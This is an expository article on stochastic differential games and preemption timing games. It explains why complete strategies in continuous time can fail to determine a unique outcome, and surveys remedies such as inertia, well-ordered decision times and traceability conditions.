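# Stochastic differential games and preemption games: strategic timing in continuous time and its foundations

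## Games, information and chance in continuous time

A continuous-time game models rivals who can act at any instant while chance events occur. Most of the subject concerns two kinds of game. In a stochastic differential game, the players continuously influence a random quantity, such as a fish stock or a price. In a timing game, each player decides only when to take an irreversible step, such as entering a market, adopting a technology or giving up a fight. A timing game is a war of attrition if each player would rather the other took the step first. It is a preemption game if, during some period, going first is better than going second, and moving at the same time is the worst outcome.

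Both families take their vocabulary (strategy, equilibrium, subgame) from games that proceed in steps. These terms do not carry over smoothly to continuous time, so the step-by-step version comes first.

### A game on a tree

An open-access textbook by Bonanno (2015) describes a card game small enough to write out in full. Adele and Ben use three cards, one black and two red. Someone shuffles the cards and puts them face down. Adele looks at the top card and tells Ben either "black" or "red", truthfully or not, and Ben then guesses its colour. He wins 9 dollars from Adele if he is right and loses 9 dollars if he is wrong.

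The game tree begins with a chance move that makes the card black with probability 1/3 and red with probability 2/3. Each branch leads to a point where Adele chooses what to say, and each statement leads to a point where Ben chooses what to guess. Ben could be at any of four points, but he cannot tell them all apart. If he hears "red", he does not know whether the card is red or Adele is lying. Game theorists group the points that a player cannot distinguish into an information set. Ben has two information sets, one for each statement, each containing two points. Adele also has two, but each contains only one point because she has seen the card. The tree together with its information sets is the extensive form of the game.

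A strategy is a complete plan, with one choice for every information set of the player, including those that play may never reach. Adele has four: tell the truth, lie, always say "black", always say "red". Ben can believe her, disbelieve her, always guess black or always guess red. An outcome is one full course of play, chance included, for example: the card is black, Adele says "red", Ben guesses red and pays. A strategy for each player, plus the card, fixes exactly one outcome. Before the shuffle the strategies fix only the odds. If Adele tells the truth and Ben always guesses black, she loses 9 dollars one time in three and wins 9 dollars otherwise, an average gain of 3. The same arithmetic gives Adele's average winnings for every pair of strategies:

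| Adele | Ben: always black | Ben: disbelieve | Ben: believe | Ben: always red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "black" | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Truth | 3 | 9 | −9 | −3 |
| Lie | 3 | −9 | 9 | −3 |
| Always "red" | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

Ben's winnings are the same numbers with the sign reversed. That makes the game zero-sum: whatever one player gains, the other loses.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. If Adele tells the truth and Ben believes her, they are not in equilibrium, because Adele would do better to lie. Once she lies, Ben would do better to stop believing her, so that is not an equilibrium either. They reach an equilibrium when Adele says the same thing whatever she sees and Ben always guesses red. Her statement then carries no information, so Ben can do no better than bet on red, the more common colour, and Adele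 loses 3 dollars on average whatever she says. This zero-sum game has a value of 3 dollars, which means that Ben can secure an average of 3 dollars however Adele plays, and Adele can hold her average loss to 3 dollars however Ben plays.

Some games have no equilibrium in fixed plans. Suppose Adele picks the card herself, says nothing and lays it face down. Ben guesses its colour, and whichever player can predict the other's choice takes 9 dollars. The players can instead use mixed strategies, which select a plan at random. If each chooses black or red with probability one half, the average payment is zero and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Bonanno notes that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium when players may use mixed strategies.

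The table above is the strategic form of the game. It leaves out the order of moves and who knew what, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, one such table can represent several different trees. This matters when players make threats. In another of Bonanno's examples, one player offers a 50–50 or a 70–30 split and the other accepts or rejects. In one Nash equilibrium, the first player offers 70–30 and the second plans to reject both offers. Neither player can gain by changing only their own plan. But the second player would prefer to accept a 50–50 offer if it were made, so the plan to reject it is part of an equilibrium only because the first player never makes that offer.

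Subgames are the remedy. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a point standing alone in its information set, contains everything that follows, and cuts through no information set on the way. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and also in every subgame. In the bargaining example only one survives, in which the first player offers 50–50 and the second accepts. (The second player would still turn down 70–30; that threat is sincere.)

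The card game has no subgame smaller than itself, because any subgame starting after the shuffle would split one of Ben's information sets. If Adele can first choose to pay Ben 1 dollar and leave, the entire card game becomes a subgame. She pays, since playing would cost her 3 dollars on average. Because the card game is then never played, Nash equilibrium alone permits a plan in which Adele would tell the truth and Ben would ignore her. Subgame perfection rules out this plan, because Ben would do better in the subgame by listening to her.

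### Information that arrives over time

In the card game chance moves once. In most continuous-time models it never stops moving, and the standard ingredient is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk whose steps become ever smaller and more frequent. Its path W is continuous and starts at zero. Its change over any interval of length t follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t, independently of everything that happened before. Modellers usually add a trend and a scale and write

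dX = μ dt + σ dW,

which means that over a short interval dt the quantity X changes by μ dt on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is σ√dt. The number μ is the drift and σ the volatility. For small dt the square root is far larger than dt itself, so at short horizons noise swamps trend. The path is so jagged that it has no slope anywhere, and once it first reaches a level it crosses that level infinitely often in the very next stretch of time, however short a stretch one takes from that moment.

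A filtration describes what players know about such a path and is the counterpart to the information set. For each time t, let F_t be the collection of events for which an observer knows by time t whether they happen. "The price went above 100 at some point in March" belongs to the collection for 31 March, but not to the one for 10 March, when the observer may still have to wait and see. The collections only grow over time, because nobody forgets, and together they form the filtration. A player acting at time t may use only the information in F_t.

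A stopping time is a random time τ that respects this rule. Formally, the event "τ has come by time t" must belong to F_t for every t. The first moment a price reaches 100 is a stopping time, because anyone with the price record can tell at any date whether it has happened yet. The moment of the price's yearly maximum is not a stopping time, because a trader on 1 June cannot know whether November will bring a higher price. A broker therefore could not carry out an instruction to sell at the year's peak.

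Stopping times do double duty in timing games. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, use them both as the players' strategies and as the points at which subgames begin. Calendar dates would be too crude for the second job. The first time a standard Brownian motion reaches a level b > 0 has the density

b / √(2πt³) · exp(−b²/2t),

which spreads over all positive times, so the probability that it falls on any particular date is zero. Suppose a player plans to stop at that moment, and the theory must say what happens if the moment comes and the player does not stop. With plans for fixed dates only, the answer would have to come from stitching together uncountably many of them, each for an event of probability zero, and in general the stitching does not yield a well-defined object.

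Other events, such as a breakthrough, a breakdown or a rival's change of mind, arrive without warning. They are naturally described by a hazard rate h(t). If the event has not happened by time t, the chance that it happens in the next short interval dt is about h(t) dt. If the waiting time has distribution function G and density g, then h = g/(1 − G). With a constant rate λ, the chance of still waiting after time t is exp(−λt) and the average wait is 1/λ. For example, a rate of 0.2 per year means an average wait of five years and a chance of about 18 percent that the event happens in the first year.

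*A Note on the Definition of Strategies in Opportunity Hunting Games* (Eilat, Neeman and Solan, 2025) models two players who make costly inspections in search of a prize. An inspection made s units of time after the last one succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−λs), where λ is a constant hazard rate. Hazard rates also describe players who randomise, such as a firm that plays a mixed strategy over quitting dates by giving up at a rate of 0.2 per year.

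### Steering and stopping

Two fishing firms share a stock X, which grows at the rate r when left alone. If they catch fish at the rates a and b, the stock follows

dX = (rX − a − b) dt + σX dW.

Each firm watches the stock and continuously adjusts its catch to maximize its expected discounted profit. A fish left in the water breeds, but the other firm may take it first. This is a stochastic differential game, in which all players act continuously instead of taking turns. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, writes the general case as dχ = V(ξ, χ) dη, where ξ collects the actions of all players, χ is the state on which their payoffs depend, and η drives the change and may be random.

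For a timing game, start with a single firm that can enter a market once, at a cost K. Let the value of a place in the market, in millions of dollars, follow a standard Brownian motion from zero, with time in years and an interest rate r. Suppose the firm plans to enter when the value first reaches b. A dollar payable at that random moment is worth exp(−b√(2r)) today, so the plan is worth

(b − K) · exp(−b√(2r)).

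Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best threshold, b = K + 1/√(2r). With an entry cost of 1 million and an interest rate of 5 percent, the threshold is about 4.16 million. The firm waits until the market is worth more than four times the entry cost because it cannot undo entry, but can still enter later if it waits.

If a second firm has the same opportunity, and the first to enter takes most of the profit, then waiting for 4.16 invites the rival to enter at 4.1, and a firm that foresees this has reason to enter sooner still. Each firm's payoff depends on whether it enters first, second or at the same time as the other. Kamada and Rao (2023), in *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games*, analyse two firms in roughly this position, with a cost of entry that varies over time and a benefit that depends on whether the competitor has entered. In *Quick or Persistent?*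 (2015), the firms choose when to switch to a new market, and every stopping time is a possible decision point. Rapsch regards timing games as the simplest nontrivial dynamic games, since each player has only a switch that flips once. That simplicity makes them useful for finding conceptual problems.

### Why continuous time, and what it costs

The entry threshold shows one advantage of continuous time. On a monthly time grid, the value might be below b one month and well above it the next, so the calculation would have to include the size of the overshoot, and the short formula would no longer hold. Kamada and Rao say continuous-time models have succeeded because they often have closed-form solutions where discrete-time versions are hard to solve.

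For games with finitely many states, *Avoiding the Curse of Dimensionality in Dynamic Stochastic Games* reports that continuous time also speeds up computation by orders of magnitude once there are more than a few state variables. The speedup comes from having fewer possible successor states to consider. In discrete time, ten variables that can each rise, fall or stay put within a period have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible successors. In continuous time, if each variable jumps at its own random moments, two of them almost never jump at the same instant, so there are only 20 possible successors, two for each variable.

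Rapsch's other argument concerns the players rather than the mathematics. A time grid presupposes some authority or natural constraint that confines everyone to its dates. An exchange that clears orders once a day is such an authority. But nothing obliges a firm to enter a market on the first of the month, and a rival who expected it to do so might well enter on the 30th. Non-cooperative game theory lets players do whatever the rules allow, so a rule that forbids acting between two dates needs a justification, and often there is none. (Rapsch also records the view that time simply is continuous, without taking a side.)

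The argument is a good one, but continuous time also lets players react with no delay, which no real firm can do. This might be a harmless idealisation if continuous time is treated as, in effect, a time grid with infinitely small gaps, the idea on which Simon and Stinchcombe (1989) build their framework in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*.

Continuous time has no next moment, unlike even the finest grid, because there is always another instant between any two. In the card game, every choice leads to a next point in the tree, so anyone who holds both plans can follow them through to the end. In continuous time, a firm that wants to enter immediately after its rival cannot name the moment at which it will do so. Riedel and Steg attribute the absence of equilibria without randomisation in many timing games to the lack of a next period in which to carry out a threat. Worse, plans that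 cover every contingency can fail to determine an outcome. Eilat and colleagues list several competing definitions of a strategy in continuous time, including plans with a compulsory pause after each action and limits of games on ever finer grids, and add one of their own.

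## When complete plans do not determine what happens

Adele and Ben each choose 0 or 1 at every instant t ≥ 0. At time t, each knows everything that happened before t, but not what the other is choosing at t. An outcome is a pair of paths that record what each player does at every instant. A strategy gives an action for every time t and every history, which is a possible record of play before t. An outcome fits a pair of strategies if, at every instant, both players do what their strategies prescribe for the history so far.

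In the card game, exactly one outcome fits each pair of strategies, given the card. Rapsch uses the game of zeros and ones to show that in continuous time the number of outcomes that fit can be infinite or zero.

### Infinitely many outcomes, or none

Suppose both players use a "follower's plan", which is to play 1 if and only if someone has played 1 before. This plan is natural for a player who does not want to go first, and it specifies an action after every history.

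The plan is consistent with both playing 0 up to and including time 5, and 1 at every later time. At any time up to 5, the history contains only zeros, so both should play 0, and they do. At any later time t, the history contains the ones they played between 5 and t, so both should play 1, and they do. The same reasoning applies to a switch just after any time u ≥ 0. Never switching also fits the plan.

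No other outcome fits the plan. Both players see the same history and follow the same plan, so they always act alike, and once they have played 1 they play 1 forever. The only remaining possibility is that they first play 1 at some time u, but the history at u contains only zeros, so the plan requires both to play 0 then.

The strategies are complete, but they leave open when, or whether, the players switch, so Adele cannot work out what hers is worth. Suppose each player earns 1 million dollars a year from the switch onwards, with an interest rate of 5 percent. A switch just after year u is then worth 20 · exp(−0.05u) million dollars today to each player. That is 20 million if they switch right after time zero, about 12 million if they switch after ten years, and nothing if they never switch.

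The problem may be the paths that the model allows. When the players switch just after 5, there is no first moment at which anyone plays 1. A modeller can exclude such outcomes by allowing only right-continuous paths. If a path of zeros and ones is right-continuous, the player keeps doing whatever they do at any instant for at least a short time afterwards. Every switch then has a first moment, and the follower's plan leads to only one outcome, in which nobody ever switches.

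But the restriction causes the opposite failure. Let both players plan to play 1 at time zero and 0 at every later time, whatever happens. If a right-continuous path starts with 1, it stays at 1 for a while, perhaps only a millionth of a second, and during that while the player should already be playing 0. If it starts with 0, it violates the plan at once. No admissible outcome fits. (With all paths admitted, the plan was harmless: a single 1 at time zero, then zeros.)

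Going back to admitting all paths does not help either. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2005), in *Trees and Extensive Forms*, describe a plan for a single player that still fails. The player plays 1 at time zero and, at every later time, plays 0 if all earlier actions were 1 and plays 1 otherwise. In effect, the player means to play 0 exactly once, at the first opportunity after time zero.

Suppose some path fits this just-once plan. It must contain a 0, because the plan requires a player who has only played 1 to play 0 at every time after zero. Say the 0 comes at time t. Then all the actions before t were 1, including those before t/2, so the player should have played 0 at t/2 but played 1. So no path fits the plan, even though there is no rival, no randomness and no restriction on paths.

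### What an earliest date does

If the players can move only at the dates 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of the three plans determines what happens. Under the follower's plan, both play 0 at date 0 because nothing has happened yet. They play 0 at date 1 because the history is a single 0, and so on at every later date. The plan of playing 1 only at the start gives 1, 0, 0, 0, …, and the just-once plan gives 1, 0, 1, 1, ….

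On these dates, two different outcomes can never both fit the same strategies. If they did, there would be an earliest date at which they differed. Both outcomes would have the same history before that date, so the strategies would prescribe the same actions at that date, which contradicts the assumption that the outcomes differ there. An outcome also exists, because we can construct it one date at a time. The actions at date 0 form the history at date 1, the strategies turn this history into the actions at date 1, and so on.

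In continuous time the uniqueness argument fails at its first step, because two paths can differ without a first time at which they differ. For example, a path that switches immediately after time 5 matches a path that never switches at every time up to and including 5, and differs from it at every later time. A player therefore has no moment at which to choose between them.

A set of times is well-ordered if every non-empty subset has an earliest element. The argument for uniqueness used only this property of the dates 0, 1, 2. Well-ordering also guarantees that at least one outcome is consistent with the strategies. If following the strategies forward failed to determine the actions at some date, there would be an earliest such date. But the actions at all the dates before it would form a history, and a strategy has an action for every history, so the actions at that date would be determined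 after all.

### Trees without a next move

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger ask when strategies lead to outcomes in any game tree, regardless of the length of play or the number of branches. This requires a description of a tree that does not rely on the idea of a next move.

They treat each point of the tree, or node, as the set of outcomes that are still possible there. The card game has eight outcomes: two colours, two statements and two guesses. The starting node contains all eight, the node after a black card contains four, and the node after Adele's statement contains two. A node precedes every other node it contains. A choice is also a set of outcomes, those it leaves open, and it can include outcomes from several nodes. When Ben guesses red after hearing "red", his choice covers outcomes with a black card and outcomes with a red one, because the two nodes where he might be lie in the same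 information set.

A continuous-time game has a tree of the same sort, whose outcomes are all the possible paths. The node at time t after a given history is the set of paths that agree with that history before t. A player at that node picks an action for time t, which rules out every path with a different action at t. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger call this the differential game. The fishing firms play a version of it with noise added.

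The tree of the differential game is well defined. It specifies who can do what at each node, and in that sense Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger regard the rules as complete. Complete rules can still be inconsistent, because one can check completeness node by node, whereas a strategy combines choices from all the nodes. Even if each choice is allowed at its node, the choices together may not produce an outcome.

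They require three things of a game:

- For every outcome, some combination of strategies leads to it.
- Every combination of strategies leads to an outcome.
- No combination leads to more than one.

The first holds in any tree they consider, since for any given path one can write a plan that keeps it open at each of its nodes. They prove that the other two hold if and only if the tree is up-discrete and regular.

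In an up-discrete tree, any non-empty set of nodes along one course of play has an earliest member. This is the well-ordering condition again, applied to nodes instead of dates. For regular trees, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger split the condition into two parts. After every move, each continuation must have a first node, and after an infinite series of moves, at least one continuation must have a first node.

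Regularity rules out a different defect. Suppose a player can stop or continue in rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the player continues forever, two outcomes A and B are possible, but nobody chooses between them, so the plan "always continue" fits both. In a regular tree, a node that directly follows an endless series of moves contains every outcome those moves left possible, so A and B cannot be separate nodes directly after the series.

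The differential game is regular, because all paths that agree before time t belong to a single node at t. It is not up-discrete, because a path has no first node after time 5. All of its failures come from not being up-discrete. The other long games that the two authors consider, such as infinitely repeated games and bargaining without a last round, meet both conditions.

Strategic interaction does not cause this problem either. According to Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, it is enough to study one imaginary player who makes all the decisions with full information. If every plan of this player leads to an outcome, so does every combination of strategies for any number of players on the same tree.

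Subgame perfection also requires strategies to lead to an outcome from histories that those strategies would never have produced, because otherwise what follows a deviation would be undefined. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger construct a game in which every strategy leads to an outcome from the start but not from every later history. The tree of this game is not regular. They prove that in a regular tree, if every strategy leads to an outcome from the start, then every strategy also leads to one from every later history.

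### Which sets of dates are safe

Rapsch calls a game well-posed if, from every history, every combination of strategies leads to exactly one outcome, and extends this condition from trees to games with actions indexed by time. By Theorem 2.3.14 of the dissertation, an extensive form built on such actions is well-posed if and only if the set of relevant times is well-ordered. The relevant times are those at which, after some history, a player still has a choice, so time can run continuously after the last decision without making the game ill-posed. Chance does not alter the condition, since Rapsch treats it as a single draw made before play and checks the game separately for each possible draw.

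A set of dates can be well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty subset has an earliest element, even when infinitely many dates precede one of its members. An example is the set of dates 1 − 1/n, which are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, together with the date 1. Infinitely many of these dates fall in any interval just before 1, so date 1 has no immediate predecessor. The history before date 1 is infinite but complete, and a player's strategy specifies an action for it. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point to a published model with this structure, Aumann and Hart's "long cheap talk", in which players exchange messages in infinitely many rounds and then act.

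The dates 1/n together with 0 are the mirror image. Infinitely many dates crowd together just after 0, so there is no first date after 0. Under the follower's plan both players play 0 at date 0. They can then play 0 at every later date, or they can play 1 at every later date, because at 1/3 someone has already played 1 at 1/4, at 1/4 someone has already played 1 at 1/5, and so on. No outcome on these dates fits the just-once plan. A 0 at date 1/3 would come too late, since the player should already have played it at 1/4, and the same objection applies to every other date.

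| Dates at which players move | Outcomes that fit the follower's plan | Outcomes that fit the just-once plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, … | one | one |
| 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … and then 1 | one | one |
| 0, and then …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 1 | two | none |
| every t ≥ 0 | infinitely many | none |

So the trouble arises when dates crowd together just after some moment, leaving no first date after it. Having infinitely many dates in a short time does not cause the trouble by itself.

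This still leaves very little of continuous time. In a well-ordered set, every date except the last has a next date, with a gap in between. Each gap contains a fraction that lies in no other gap. There are only countably many fractions, so there are only countably many dates. The firm that plans to enter a market when its value first reaches 4.16 million dollars has to wait until the next date, because the chance that the value first reaches that level on one of countably many dates fixed in advance is zero. The fishing firms cannot vary their catch continuously either, since each must hold its catch constant from one date to the next.

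The theorem concerns players who can react. If each player knows only the time, a strategy is just a function of time, and two such functions always determine exactly one pair of paths, even in continuous time, provided that all paths are admissible. Rapsch makes this observation about a player with no memory. But such a model leaves out most of what timing games are about, because rivals cannot respond to each other.

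### Would anyone choose such plans?

One might answer that a theory of sensible players could leave these plans out, because no firm intends to be in a market for a single instant.

This is wrong, at least for the follower's plan. Waiting until somebody else has moved is ordinary behaviour. If 0 stands for cooperating and 1 for defecting, the follower's plan is also the textbook repeated-game strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for ever.

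The answer also assumes that players can rank all their plans. A sensible player rejects a plan because another has a better outcome, but a plan with no outcome, or with infinitely many, cannot be compared in this way. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger care about the problem because players who cannot evaluate their strategies may be unable to decide at all. The difficulty remains even if the equilibrium strategies are well behaved, because confirming that nobody gains by deviating requires evaluating every deviation, including those without a single outcome.

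A modeller can still ban the troublesome plans, and people who work on stochastic differential games usually do so by admitting only strategies for which the equation governing the state has a unique solution. But such a ban changes what a strategy is. Rapsch argues that strategies follow from the outcomes, the decision points and the players' information, rather than from a separate choice by the modeller, so every complete plan counts as one.

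Requiring right-continuous paths rules out the plan of playing 1 at time zero and 0 ever after. Adele may play 1 at time zero, and she may play 0 at any later time, but she may not do all of these together. Whether she may play 1 at time zero therefore depends on what she will do later. Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, objects to this dependence. In an extensive form, what a player can do at a decision point should be settled by the time play gets there.

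It can also be unclear whose plan to ban. In a slight variant of the follower's plan, each player plays 1 if and only if *the other* has played 1 before. If Ben instead plays 1 from time 3 onwards, whatever Adele does, her plan leads to exactly one outcome, in which she plays 1 at every time after 3. The same is true with the roles reversed. But if both use the plan, infinitely many outcomes fit, as before. A ban would have to either make Adele's permitted strategies depend on Ben's or deny both players a plan that works against many opponents.

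It would not be fair to treat all such restrictions as arbitrary, though.

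## Restricting strategies so that one outcome follows

No real firm reacts without delay, so a model that excludes instant reactions may describe firms more accurately. Most proposed restrictions start from this observation. They rule out some plans but still let players act at any instant.

### Inertia

The best-known restriction is inertia, which comes from *Continuous Time Repeated Games* (Bergin and Macleod, 1993). For every time t and every history before t, there must be a later time s such that the strategy prescribes the same action from t until s, whatever anyone does in the meantime. This interval can be as short as the player likes, and its length can depend on the history.

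Suppose two different outcomes fit the same inertial strategies, and let t be the time up to which they agree. The history before t is the same in both, so each player holds the same action in both for a while from t onwards. The outcomes then agree beyond t, which contradicts the definition of t. An outcome also exists, because the opening actions last until the shortest pause ends, the history up to then determines the next actions, and so on. If infinitely many pauses end before time 1, the history before time 1 is still complete, and play continues from there.

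Inertia excludes the follower's plan, "play 1 if and only if someone has played 1 before". If both players have played 0 at all times before t, what Adele does just after t depends on whether Ben plays 1 at t, so her action isn't fixed in advance over any interval after t, however short. Inertia does allow her to switch to 1 a fixed time after the first 1, such as a day. If both players do this, the only outcome is that nobody ever plays 1.

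The delay leaves Adele with no best reaction time. Suppose Ben earns an extra 1 million dollars a year until she answers his defection. If she takes a day, he gains about 2,700 dollars. Half a day would be better for her, and a quarter of a day better still. Giving everyone the same fixed pause would remove this problem but would amount to playing in discrete time, as Rosu (2006) points out in *Multi-Stage Game Theory in Continuous Time*.

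Bergin and Macleod instead add the limits of inertial strategies. If a sequence of plans that react after a day, an hour, a second and so on converges, its limit also counts as a strategy, and the outcome of that strategy is the limit of the plans' outcomes. If Ben plays 1 from time 3, the delayed followers switch closer and closer to time 3 as the delay shrinks. Two delayed followers playing each other never switch, however short the delay, so they would not switch in the limit either. Rosu follows this construction closely and applies it to sellers on an exchange, who want to undercut a rival immediately if the rival raises a price too far.

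However, whether the sequence converges depends on how one measures distance. Rosu counts two strategies as close only if they lead to nearly the same outcome against every strategy of the rivals. Suppose Ben plays 1 for half a second and then checks whether Adele has followed. If she has, he plays 1 forever, and otherwise he plays 0 forever. Reaction times of 0.4 and 0.6 seconds then lead to very different outcomes, and Ben can separate any two reaction times by checking at a moment between them. The sequence of ever faster followers therefore does not converge by this measure. Immediate reaction is its limit only if the modeller excludes such rivals or measures distance differently.

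According to Rosu, when a limit exists, a combination of limit strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if and only if every sequence of inertial strategies converging to it is an approximate equilibrium in which the possible gain from deviating shrinks to zero. The theory does not narrow down behaviour much. Bergin and Macleod report that in many cases any feasible combination of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player can secure alone.

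Perry and Reny, in *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers* (1993), apply pauses to bargaining. Two players can make offers whenever they like, but after making one, a player must wait a fixed time before making another. This wait does not guarantee an outcome, because a player could still follow the just-once plan of staying quiet at time zero and making a single offer at the first opportunity afterwards. According to Kern (2014), in *Four Essays on Decision and Game Theory*, Perry and Reny also require a player to stay quiet for some time after every decision, even a decision to stay quiet. Given the wait between offers, this condition is necessary and sufficient for an outcome to exist.

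In bargaining, the follower's plan is to answer an offer at once. The condition rules this out but allows an answer after a thousandth of a second. Perry and Reny find that if players can react arbitrarily quickly, though not instantly, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has an efficient outcome resembling that of Rubinstein's model, where bargainers take turns.

### Plans with an identifiable next move

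In 1992 Maxwell Stinchcombe asked how many strategies a modeller can allow before play has no outcome or more than one. In his answer, as Kern describes it, an outcome is a list of the times at which players change their actions, together with the new actions, and these times must be well-ordered. At every point in the game, if a strategy calls for further changes by the player, one of them must come first, and the strategy must identify it. A player may also make only finitely many changes at a single instant.

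The just-once plan fails because it calls for a 0 at every time after zero, and there is no earliest such time. The follower's plan, taken literally, fails for the same reason, since after a rival moves at time 3 it calls for a 1 at every later time. But Stinchcombe allows more than one change at an instant, so a follower can answer at time 3 itself. If both players use this version of the plan, neither ever moves.

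To find the outcome, the modeller identifies the next change each strategy prescribes, carries out the earliest, and repeats the process. Stinchcombe's set of strategies is maximal. If the modeller relaxes the requirement that the next change be identifiable for even one player, or the limit on changes at one instant for all players, some combination of strategies has either no outcome or more than one.

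Kawamori (2022), in *Strategies in Deterministic Totally-Ordered-Time Games*, gives conditions that are weaker than inertia and apply to many kinds of time, from the dates 0, 1, 2 to the continuum. The times must be totally ordered, which means that of any two different times one is earlier, and they must have a beginning and no missing limits. A strategy must then satisfy three conditions after every history:

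- Whatever path the rivals take, the player has at least one path that fits the strategy.
- On every path that fits, the periods during which the player's action stays constant are well-ordered.
- If two outcomes share the history and both fit the player's strategy, the player acts the same way in both for at least a short time.

The last condition resembles inertia, but the short period in which a player does nothing can depend on which two outcomes one compares. In an example from Kamada and Rao, Adele plans to move at time 2t if Ben first moves at time t. This plan is not inertial, because Ben could move arbitrarily soon after time zero, so no initial period is short enough to guarantee that Adele does nothing during it. But for any two given times at which Ben might first move, there is a short period at the start in which Adele does nothing in either case.

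The follower's plan fails Kawamori's last condition in continuous time, because Adele's actions immediately after t depend on whether Ben plays 1 at t. On a monthly grid, every plan passes. Kawamori proves that the conditions exclude no strategies when time is well-ordered. It is reasonable to require this of any such restriction, because strategies already determine a single outcome when time is well-ordered.

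### Building the pause into the tree

Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Johannes Kern object to any restriction on strategies because, as Rapsch also argues, the extensive form already determines what the strategies are. In a joint chapter of Kern's dissertation, they therefore change the game tree instead.

In the action-reaction framework, each player first chooses an action and then how long to keep it. When that time runs out, the player may switch. If somebody switches, every player who has not switched can react immediately, and then all the players choose new lengths of time. Nobody can react unless somebody has switched. The players see each other's actions but not the chosen lengths of time.

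A switch at time 3 takes effect at 3, and a reaction to it is in effect at every time after 3. Neither player can then change again immediately unless a rival switches. The decision points along any course of play are therefore well-ordered, although they can fall at any real number. Alós-Ferrer and Kern prove that the tree is up-discrete and regular, so every combination of strategies leads to exactly one outcome.

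Adele can be a follower in this game. She plays 0, renews that choice whenever its time runs out, and reacts with 1 if Ben plays 1. If Ben switches at 3, she plays 1 at every time after 3, as the follower's plan requires. If Ben is a follower too, both play 0 forever. They cannot both switch just after time 5, because neither has played 1 by then and so neither has a switch to react to.

Restricting strategies in this way rules out some outcomes, such as a player playing 1 at a single instant and 0 immediately before and after it. The framework suits firms that occasionally change a price or enter a market, but not the fishing firms, which vary their catch continuously.

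### Acting when a random process hits a level

Inertia causes a new difficulty when the value of a market moves randomly, because a firm that commits to a pause of any length risks missing the moment at which it planned to enter. Suppose the firm that plans to enter when the value first reaches 4.16 million dollars sees that the value is 10,000 dollars short. The chance of reaching the threshold is about 35 percent within an hour and less than one in a billion within a minute, but it is positive for every interval, however short.

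Kamada and Rao use a game between woodcutters to show what this excludes. The volume of a forest follows a Brownian motion with a floor at zero. The woodcutters can cut only if all take part, and they divide the wood, less a fixed cost κ, in proportion to what each claims. In the best symmetric equilibrium, they cut the whole forest whenever its volume reaches a threshold x, and if anyone deviates, cooperation ends for good.

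Let α be the number for which a dollar payable when a freshly cut forest next reaches volume x is worth exp(−αx) today. With no trend and a volatility of 1, α is √(2r), as in the entry example. If n woodcutters share equally, each one's prospects at the moment of cutting are worth

(x − κ) / (n · (1 − exp(−αx))).

A woodcutter who claims nearly everything gets almost x − κ, but only once. Cooperation therefore holds only if x is at most ln(n/(n − 1))/α. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the limit is about 2.19 for two woodcutters and 1.28 for three. With a cost of 1, waiting until the volume reaches 2.90 would be efficient, but two woodcutters have to cut at 2.19 because at larger volumes each would gain more by grabbing the wood than by cooperating.

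After a cutting, the forest has some chance of growing back to the threshold within any length of time, however short. The equilibrium therefore violates what Kamada and Rao call uniform inertia, in which the length of the pause cannot depend on future chance events. They report that adding limits of inertial strategies does not help here. One could settle for nearly optimal strategies on a fine time grid, but showing that they are nearly optimal requires comparing them with strategies off the grid, whose payoffs are not yet defined.

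Under what Kamada and Rao call pathwise inertia, the pause can instead depend on how chance will unfold. The woodcutters' strategies satisfy this version because a continuous path needs some time to cover any distance. It still excludes another of their examples, in which an oil refinery delivers each batch as soon as it has processed it. Small batches take almost no time to process, and the oil well could send one at any moment, so no pause can be guaranteed, however short, even when the future oil price is given.

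Kamada and Rao replace inertia with two conditions, for games in which players make separate moves and otherwise do nothing. A strategy is traceable if, after any history, at least one course of play is consistent with it when the rivals make no further moves. It is frictional if, on every course of play consistent with it, the player moves only finitely many times in any finite period. Both conditions need only hold with probability one.

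Traceability and frictionality together yield a single path of play. Traceability gives each player's strategy a course of play on the assumption that nobody else will move, and frictionality ensures that if this course contains any moves, one of them is the earliest. The earliest of these moves across all players is the one that happens, and repeating the step from that point gives the next move. Because only finitely many moves can occur in any finite period, the steps eventually cover every date.

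The follower's plan is not frictional if playing 1 counts as a move, because the plan is consistent with a path that has ones at every time after 5. If the follower instead moves only once, immediately after the rival, the plan is not traceable, because there is no first moment after the rival's move.

Frictionality also restricts strategies in some games where no restriction is necessary. For example, when the dates are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, followed by 1, any plan leads to an outcome, but frictionality rules out plans in which a player moves at every date. Kawamori's conditions allow such plans.

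### Making behaviour measurable

To calculate an expected payoff, one needs more than a unique path for every realisation of chance. One also needs the probability that Adele moves by a given date, but some sets of chance events are too irregular to have a probability. Sets that do have one are called measurable.

Kamada and Rao construct a case in which a player's strategy leaves some events without a probability only against certain rival strategies. Suppose chance draws a number between 0 and 1 at time 1, and let S be a non-measurable set of such numbers. If Ben does nothing at time 1, Adele moves at time 2. If he moves at time 1, she moves at time 2 when the number is in S, and otherwise at 1 plus the number. Ben's plan is to move at time 1, and again at time 3 if Adele moved at time 2. Under these strategies, the event that Adele moves at time 2 has no probability, and neither does the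 event that Ben moves at time 3. Ben's plan is harmless in itself, since his move at time 3 only copies the irregularity in Adele's strategy.

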